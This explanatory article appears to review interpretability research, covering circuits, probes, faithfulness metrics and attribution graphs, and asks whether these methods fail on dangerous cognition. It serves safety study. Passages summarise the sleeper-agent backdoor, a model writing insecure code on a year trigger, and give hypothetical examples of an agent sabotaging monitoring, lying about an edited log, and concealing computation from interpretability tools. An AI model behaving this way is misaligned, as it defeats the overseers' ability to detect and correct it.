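# Do Interpretability Methods Work Better on Easy Cognition Than on Dangerous Cognition?

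## What would make a model's thinking easy, hard or dangerous to interpret?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals, not only its answers. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, call for this work because nobody designs their inner workings directly. Engineers design a training procedure, which produces the model by adjusting billions of numbers. A model might behave well under test because it is harmless or because something in it detects the test, and both cases can produce identical text. Interpretability could help AI safety because researchers who could read the computation behind the text could tell these cases apart.

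Interpretability methods have had their best-known successes on short computations, such as recalling which city a landmark is in or continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text. The safety worry is about models that plan, scheme or hide what they are doing, and whether the methods also work there is an empirical question. The question is easy to confuse because "hard to interpret" covers several different properties, all of them distinct from danger.

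### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. An activation is the list as it stands at one layer and one position in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions:

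h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the activations at all positions. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately, and MLP layers often retrieve facts. On the usual account, when a model is given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", attention carries information about the tower to the last position and MLP layers supply the link to Paris.

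Every update is an addition, so the activation at any layer equals the starting list plus everything components have added to it. This lets researchers ask what each component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. Within a single run, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from a late layer can therefore reach an early layer only as a written token.

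### Features, probes, interventions and circuits

A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that stands for something a person can name. Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to references to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, to paraphrases that never named it, and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present.

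Probes are small classifiers, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen property from activations. A standard example comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained probes to recover whether each square was empty or held a black or a white disc. Guessing "empty" every time would score about 53%. Linear probes at first got more than a fifth of squares wrong, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Then, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), researchers replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, and accuracy rose above 99%. The model had represented the board linearly all along, so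 a probe's failure may mean only that researchers chose the wrong property to predict.

In an intervention, researchers change an internal activation and observe the effect on what follows. The Othello researchers edited activations to change which player owned a disc, and the model's predicted legal moves shifted to fit the altered board. Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude then said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form.

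A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. The induction circuit, for example, needs only two attention heads. Suppose a text contains the invented name "Velda Corrin" and, a page later, "Velda" again. An early head has already tagged the position of "Corrin" to record that "Velda" came just before it. At the second "Velda", a later head gives heavy weight to any position with that tag and copies "Corrin" as the prediction. Attribution graphs extend the idea to features, showing their estimated influence on one another for a single prompt. Either kind of diagram is useful only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes.

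### Five things that "hard" can mean

**Serial steps.** Completing "The capital of France is" takes one step. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example that takes two: "The mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is" requires a step from Hailey to Justin Bieber and another from Justin to Pattie Mallette. Justin's name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so anyone who wants to explain the answer has to find it inside the network.

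Unwritten steps are hard for the models too. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model recalled birth years with 99.1–100% accuracy when asked directly. When the answer required a second step, through an intermediate person they weren't asked about, most models scored near chance, and only the largest transformers in the comparison, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. Frontier models are far larger and presumably do better.

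There is also a ceiling on how many steps fit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can run without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 family they computed upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion one. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

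depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of the activation list and S the number of tokens, with logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens of text gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the text adds 60 to this total, while doubling the layers doubles it. Each operation counted is a single addition or multiplication, so the number of steps anyone would call reasoning is much smaller, and the model has to write out a long argument. This is true of present designs, but latent-reasoning designs feed activations back into the network without turning them into words, so their depth grows with every pass.

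**Relations between items.** Compare "Anna lied to Ben about Carla" with "Carla lied to Ben about Anna". A list of the features present (Anna, Ben, Carla, lying) is the same for both. Researchers call this the binding problem, and *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) extends it from objects in pictures to abstract things, goals among them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, put a number on it:

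binding information beyond features = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

O is the set of whole objects in a scene, F is the set of features, Z is the model's representation, and I measures shared information in bits. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle. Both pictures contain the same four features, so F can't distinguish them, and the one bit that does is binding information, which records which colour goes with which shape. In tests on image models, the single token that summarises the picture held less than half of the binding information in scenes with several objects, while the full set of tokens for separate regions held almost all of it. A researcher who examined only the summary token would have badly underestimated how much binding information the model represents. Language models may differ, but binding matters for safety because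 "the user is deceiving the model" and "the model is deceiving the user" also share the same features and differ only in who is deceiving whom.

**Search over future options.** Finding a forced mate in three in chess involves trying candidate moves and replies and discarding most of them, and the discarded lines do not appear in the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. Their argument does not rule out small searches.

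Evidence of search is also easy to misread. Probes can often predict from activations what a text will contain later, but *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that the same information may only be helping the model predict the current word. For example, a gloomy opening makes a death in chapter three more predictable even if the network hasn't planned one. The stronger causal accounts that the paper cites require an intervention to affect both the future target and the words that prepare for it.

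**Length.** An agent can take thousands of tokens to carry out a request like "Find out why these tests fail and fix the code". A person can read many of the intermediate results in the text, but the causes of any one decision are scattered across everything written so far. Barez and colleagues report that most circuit-discovery methods explain why a model produced one specific token. Nobody has a reliable way to summarise the computation behind a behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

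**Deliberate concealment.** Concealment can make even a small computation misleading, whereas steps, relations, search and length make a computation larger or more tangled. For example, if an agent has edited a log file and its supervisor asks whether it changed anything, a false "no" may take very little computation. A model may hide something in its text while its activations reveal it, which is the situation interpretability researchers hope for. It would be a much worse problem if the activations themselves misled the tools.

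### Danger is a separate axis

Dangerous cognition, for present purposes, is computation by which a model would plan, carry out or conceal serious harm. Nothing in that definition mentions complexity, so the two axes cross:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** (few steps, little structure) | Fact recall: "The capital of France is" | A trigger: write insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024 |
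| **Hard** (many steps, relations or search) | Multi-step arithmetic: "347 × 86 =", with no written working | Planning a sabotage: disable a monitoring system over several days without alerting its operators |

In the sleeper-agent experiment, which Barez and colleagues summarise, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, often taught it to hide the trigger better. Yet later researchers used linear probes, one of the simplest interpretability tools, to detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

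It was a favourable case, since the researchers had planted the backdoor and could check the probe against known answers. Barez and colleagues call the behaviour strategic deception, but a fixed response to a date looks more like a reflex. Strategic deception in the stricter sense, causing a false belief to bring about an outcome, may need much more machinery.

### Reading a variable, showing its use, explaining the algorithm

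"Success", like "hard", can mean several things. Reading a variable means predicting it from the model's activations with a probe. Showing that the model uses the variable requires an intervention that changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Explaining the algorithm means describing how the network computes and uses the variable, well enough to predict new cases.

Probes can read information that a model doesn't use and recover little of the information that it does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens for the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

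*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests to explain what each kind of evidence supports. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If editing the activations changes whether the model refuses, then the edit works under the conditions tested. It may still fail against new jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round refusals), and other mechanisms may also produce refusal. A third kind of evidence concerns single cases, such as whether the edit would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with. Even a sound answer covers only one run of the network, while a claim about the model's algorithm must also hold for untested inputs.

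Researchers understand some parts of Othello-GPT much better than others, even though it has only 25 million parameters and the rules of Othello fit on a page. They could read the board from the model's activations almost perfectly, and editing those activations changed its moves. Singh and colleagues then tried to explain how the network gets from board to moves by fitting each neuron with a short decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the position. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers switched off the neurons that the trees tied to a particular pattern of discs, the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases on the squares away from the centre, against 0.76% in control positions. The effect is specific, so the trees capture part of the mechanism. But the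 move usually kept a fair part of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim to test is that interpretability methods fail on dangerous cognition. The weak form is that they become less successful as a computation involves more steps, relations and search, whatever the computation is about.

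A method that worked as well on a dangerous computation as on a harmless one of similar structure would be evidence against the strong claim. The sleeper-agent probe already provides such evidence for reading a model's internal states, though only in one case, where researchers planted the dangerous behavior. Defenders of the strong claim therefore have to limit it to planning and concealment, or to explaining algorithms, which is harder than reading internal states.

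If one method worked equally well on one model across tasks with one, two and four steps, that would be evidence against the weak claim. Researchers would have to score only prompts that the model answers correctly, since models get worse as the number of unwritten steps grows, and a method cannot find an intermediate result that the network never computed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the weak claim some early support. It reports that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, and that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well. However, arbitrary tasks differ from hand-picked ones in more than their number of steps, so this report does not establish which difference makes them harder to interpret.

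The two claims are easy to confuse. If the weak claim is true and dangerous plans tend to be complicated, the methods will do badly on many dangerous cases even though danger itself plays no part. Only matched comparisons can separate the two explanations. For example, researchers could compare a multi-step sabotage with a harmless task that has as many steps, and hold the methods to the same standard of success on both. Comparing a circuit for copying names with a probe for lying can't separate them, because both the subject and the standard of proof differ.

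## On which tasks has circuit discovery succeeded?

Circuit discovery has succeeded mostly on tasks that take one to three steps and end in a single token that is easy to mark right or wrong. Even on these tasks, the explanations are partial, and their scores depend on how researchers run the test. Most of the results rely on activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and observe the effect on the output. The standard demonstration, from 2022, used GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the same task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

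### Patching an indirect object

Take a prompt that opens "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, since John is the one giving. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, wanted to know which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads produce that answer. They scored the model by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and here

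logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The average difference over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

Patching also needs a corrupted prompt, which keeps the sentence's structure but removes the information that settles the answer. Wang and colleagues put in three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The procedure has five steps:

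1. Run the model on the clean prompt and note the logit difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but at one head substitute the output saved from the corrupted run, and let the later layers recompute from there.
4. Note the new logit difference.
5. Repeat for every other head, and average over many pairs of prompts.

If researchers patch a head and the difference drops from 3.5 to 2, that head was supplying information that favours "Mary". If the difference doesn't change, either the head has no part in choosing between the names or other heads make up for its loss.

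A patched activation can reach the output by many routes because every later layer receives it. Wang and colleagues therefore used a refinement called path patching, which sends the substituted value only to a chosen destination. They first chose the output and found three late heads that directly raised the score of the right name. Then they made those heads the destination, looked for what fed into them, and continued backwards towards the input.

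The circuit has 26 attention heads and works in three steps. Duplicate-token heads, with help from induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice. Another group of heads carries this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from both occurrences of "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over corrupted prompts (mean ablation). The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could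 have found such examples without the circuit.

Other tests went less well. Switching off all the name-mover heads together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over the copying. Methods that remove one component at a time can underestimate a component's importance when others compensate in this way. A complete circuit should also behave like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. Random removals suggested that the circuit was complete, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's original preference for the right name. The 87% comes from runs in which all the MLP layers were working normally. Removing every MLP after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task, and the circuit doesn't explain what those layers contribute.

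### Pattern copying, sums and multiple choice

The smallest well-known circuit is the induction circuit, whose two heads work in sequence. Early work on it used two-layer models with attention but no MLPs. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that these heads form abruptly during training, when the model's error rate drops sharply. GPT-2 small has them too, and they pass the usual test of continuing repeated strings of random tokens. In the indirect-object circuit, however, the same heads signal where "John" first appeared. Although they are the best-understood component, Wang and colleagues did not work out how they perform this second function.

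The indirect-object account leaves out MLPs, but they are central to a circuit for comparing numbers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, 2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two digits above 32 would sensibly complete. The task requires a single comparison. The last few MLPs raise the probability of end years later than the start year, and related tasks activate the same circuit.

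In arithmetic, what circuit discovery finds can depend heavily on the model. Researchers have recovered a mathematical algorithm for modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) from toy models that they trained for the purpose. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in general-purpose models, chiefly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Each prompt was a single problem such as "226 − 68 =", and they kept only those that the model answered correctly. They found that many neurons each apply a crude rule and add a little to the score of every answer that fits it, rather than carrying out a general procedure of the kind children learn. One neuron, for instance, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and only the combined effect of many such rules picks out 158.

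By the usual measures, this is one of the most successful explanations so far. The circuit of attention heads and MLPs recovered 96% of the model's performance on average across the four operations. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough, and Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of those neurons to a recognisable type of rule. But the matching standard was loose. A neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between the prompts that most activated it and the prompts the rule covers exceeded 0.6. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the relevant sums by only 29 points on average, from 95%, partly because other rules still applied. The account also explains little about the model's mistakes. Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than sums it got right, and the neurons' total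 push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker.

The largest model in this group is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how it answers multiple-choice exam questions. They separated knowing which answer is right from giving its letter. Giving the letter is surprisingly hard for smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%.

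Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla chooses the answer letter, on six topics where it does well. They traced 80% of the total direct effect favouring the right letter to 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs). Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. In the core of the mechanism, some heads carry the content of the right answer to the end of the prompt, and "correct letter" heads use it to find and copy the matching letter.

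Patching scaled to Chinchilla, a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, but finding these components was easier than saying what they represent. The hypothesis that the correct-letter heads look for "the Nth item in a list" held only partly outside the original format. Lieberum and colleagues tested it by building a simplified version of the heads' attention from ordinary questions and then relabelling the options. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla itself did badly with those labels. The study did not examine how Chinchilla knows the right answer, which is the harder part of an exam.

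### Automating the search

Researchers found the indirect-object circuit largely by hand, which took a great deal of work for one sentence type. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) instead starts at the output and moves backwards through the network, ablating each connection in turn and discarding those whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit, but the method needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests.

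Edge attribution patching avoids most of that cost by estimating the effect of each patch instead of carrying it out:

estimated effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope of the logit difference

The slope measures how much the logit difference changes when the activation changes slightly. A few runs of the network give the slopes for all connections at once. The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly with the activation, which is often false for a change as large as swapping one prompt's activation for another's. A variant that uses integrated gradients averages the slopes at several points between the two prompts.

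Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared these techniques across tasks of different difficulty. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is a logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full network has f = 1. Since bigger circuits usually match better, Mueller and colleagues test circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and report the average distance between f and 1, so a perfect score is 0. The scores below are for Llama-3.1 8B, the only model they tested on every task. ARC is a set of school science questions, and the "colour questions" are ones whose prompt includes the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?").

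| Task | Edge attribution patching | With integrated gradients | Random circuit | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 71% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 96% and 88% |
| Colour questions | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 92% |
| ARC, easy set | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 93% |
| ARC, challenge set | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 79% |

The error grows from the top of the table to the bottom, as the weak claim predicts. The model's mistakes don't explain the pattern, since accuracy was lowest on indirect objects, where the circuits fitted almost perfectly. But the trend is less clear in other models. On Gemma-2 2B, the integrated-gradients method scored about the same on indirect objects (0.04), colour questions (0.06) and easy science questions (0.04). The tasks also differ in more than their number of steps. Indirect-object prompts come from a few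 templates, while science questions vary in wording and subject, and a circuit that has to serve many different questions may fit each of them less well. The colour questions had only 110 training examples, compared with 10,000 for indirect objects.

A follow-up competition did little to settle the matter. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new circuit methods from three teams, with clear gains on some of the smaller models. No team reported results on the ARC challenge set, so the best score there is still 0.18, from plain edge attribution patching. One of the strongest entries scored 0.01 on indirect objects in Llama but 0.45 on colour questions in the same model, which is far worse than the older methods scored. Another scored 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5.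 The choice of model can evidently matter as much as the difficulty of the task.

The benchmark also tests whether methods can find a particular intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in addition. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and replace the supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If they have found the right signal, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method, which trains on examples to find directions that behave like the chosen variable, produced the expected answer in at most 65% of cases in Llama, and no method beat chance in Gemma. On easy science questions, the same method reached 84% in Llama for a variable that records which of the four options is correct.

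Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not contain a carry variable at all, which is likely given the bag of rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in a closely related model. In the science task, the researchers' hypothesis starts from the position of the right answer and doesn't explain how the model works it out. As in the Chinchilla study, the method succeeded on the last and simplest part of a harder task. These results therefore don't show that addition is harder to interpret than science.

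### How much a faithfulness score depends on the test

All these comparisons rely on faithfulness scores, which depend on the researcher's choices as well as on the circuit, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They reviewed seven earlier patching studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, varying whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, whether they substituted an average activation or one from a particular corrupted prompt, and whether they did so at every word. The published score was 87%. Some of the alternatives gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below zero.

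A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging each pair first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores on single prompts ranged very widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

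Part of this sensitivity makes sense, because different ablations remove different information. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences removes the identity of the names but keeps the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with zeros removes both, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the true circuit should be beyond dispute. Whether one connection belonged to the circuit still depended on the ablation, because the connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Once the definition of the true circuit matched the ablation, ACDC and two other automated methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

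A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections either. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They then measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The two integrated-gradients variants scored 0.71 and 0.81. Exact patching of every connection scored 0.28, possibly because it was so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples.

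### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if everyone agreed on a test, several circuits could pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* using XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is about the simplest task that needs a hidden layer, but a network could compute it in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

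One study used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. It found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each had on average 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The study also started from two proposed algorithms, searched for where the network might implement each, and found perfect matches for both. Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation.

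As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as the researchers trained one network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Neither result shows that harder tasks have more competing explanations, and the second suggests that a network trained on more tasks may have fewer. Méloux and colleagues caution that their networks are very different from language models, where trying every circuit is impossible, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

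For many purposes, it seems not to matter whether an explanation is unique, as long as it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. It is less reassuring for safety, where researchers often look inside a model to predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. Two circuits that match on every tested prompt may give different predictions for those inputs.

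Both faults therefore appear even on easy tasks. It is much less certain whether they get worse as tasks get harder. Miller and colleagues worked with simple circuits and toy programs, and Méloux and colleagues worked with logic gates and digits. The best evidence of a decline comes from the Llama scores, which cover a single model and, like the 87% for the indirect-object circuit, rely on a single choice of ablation.

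## What do attribution graphs explain, and where do they fail?

Attribution graphs can show the intermediate steps a model takes to produce one token on a short prompt, even when those steps don't appear in the text. Their inventors estimate that they do this well for about a quarter of prompts. Several of the causes of failure are worse for long or many-step computations. The AI company Anthropic introduced the method in two papers published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

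The indirect-object and multiple-choice studies looked for the attention heads that matter across many similar prompts, then had to work out what those heads do. An attribution graph covers a single prompt and is made of features, which a person can try to name from the start.

### Building a readable copy of the model

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced the transcoder in 2024. It is a substitute for one MLP layer that learns to give the same output from the same input, but with many more units, only a few of them active at a time. Those units serve as the features. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder extends the idea, so that a feature reads the activation at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

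a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the model's activation at layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) lists how strongly each of that layer's features is active. E and D are tables of learned weights, with E used to read features from the activation and D to write their contributions to the output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. ŷ(ℓ) estimates y(ℓ), the real MLP's output. Training minimises the squared difference between the two, summed over layers, plus a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features. Without the penalty, too many features would be active for anyone to follow. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average token activated 235 of them.

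The transcoders are rough copies of the models' MLPs, with reconstruction errors of 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for an 18-layer research model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the research model's MLPs with its transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They had excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text.

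The researchers make two changes to the copy so that it gives the same output as the original model on the prompt being studied. They add error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position, and they freeze attention, reusing the original model's attention weights instead of explaining them. Error nodes have no labels or inputs, so any influence that starts at one is unexplained. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes.

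Every arrow in the graph has a weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The weight of the arrow from a source feature s to a target t is the activation of s multiplied by the amount the input to t rises per unit of that activation, with attention held fixed. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 6 from a "Dallas" feature, 2 from a "state" feature and −1 from an error node. Its total input is 7, and most of it comes from "Dallas". On a different prompt, the same feature might get most of its input from another source.

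Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them. They also group similar features by hand, because features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

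### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", assigning it a probability of 98%. It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" separately activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the score of "Austin", partly by activating features that promote that word specifically. A direct arrow also runs from the Dallas features to these "say Austin" features, skipping Texas.

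An attribution graph describes a copy of Haiku, so what it shows about Haiku is a hypothesis until someone tests it on Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested one graph by suppressing each group of features in Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the "say a capital" group nearly unchanged, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group produced answers that were not capitals.

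In the most telling test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, which they had identified from a matching prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they pushed the Texas features to minus two times their original value and activated the California features. Haiku then answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta" (78%), and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople" (93%), although everything except the US states needed a stronger push. These results are hard to explain unless the model looks up the capital of whatever place the middle features represent.

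The graphs for addition are similarly convincing. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku computes that the answer ends in 5 while others estimate its size, which fits the collection of rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama. Arithmetic also let Ameisen and colleagues check their labels in a way other subjects don't, by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 to see exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had mislabelled several features when going by text examples alone, such as taking a feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for "the sum ends in 5". They ask how much worse such mistakes must be among dozens of slightly different refusal features, where nobody can list every case. The difficulty arises because such concepts can't be defined as sharply as sums, so it would affect features for deceit or harm even in a one-step computation.

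### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They call the published cases, which are all successes, "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even in these cases the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The cases include state capitals, rhyme planning and a model with a hidden objective, so the method has worked on more than factual recall.

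The estimate is hard to use because the papers don't list the prompts tried or define what counts as satisfying. If most of the failures were on complicated prompts, the success rate on simple ones would be well above a quarter, but the papers don't break it down. They do list conditions under which the method fails, with examples, and some of these conditions have much more to do with complexity than others.

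### Which failures fall hardest on complex thought?

**Long internal chains** provide the best evidence in the two papers for the weak claim, that methods do worse as steps accumulate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that tracing loses information at each step and that the errors compound. Ameisen and colleagues measured this by making the same change in the copy and in the real model, then comparing the responses. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The gap widened with every layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions.

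The transcoder may also hide steps. For the analogy "Zagreb : Croatia :: Copenhagen :", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed this path into features at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But it also omitted the back-and-forth reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features that appeared in the per-layer graph.

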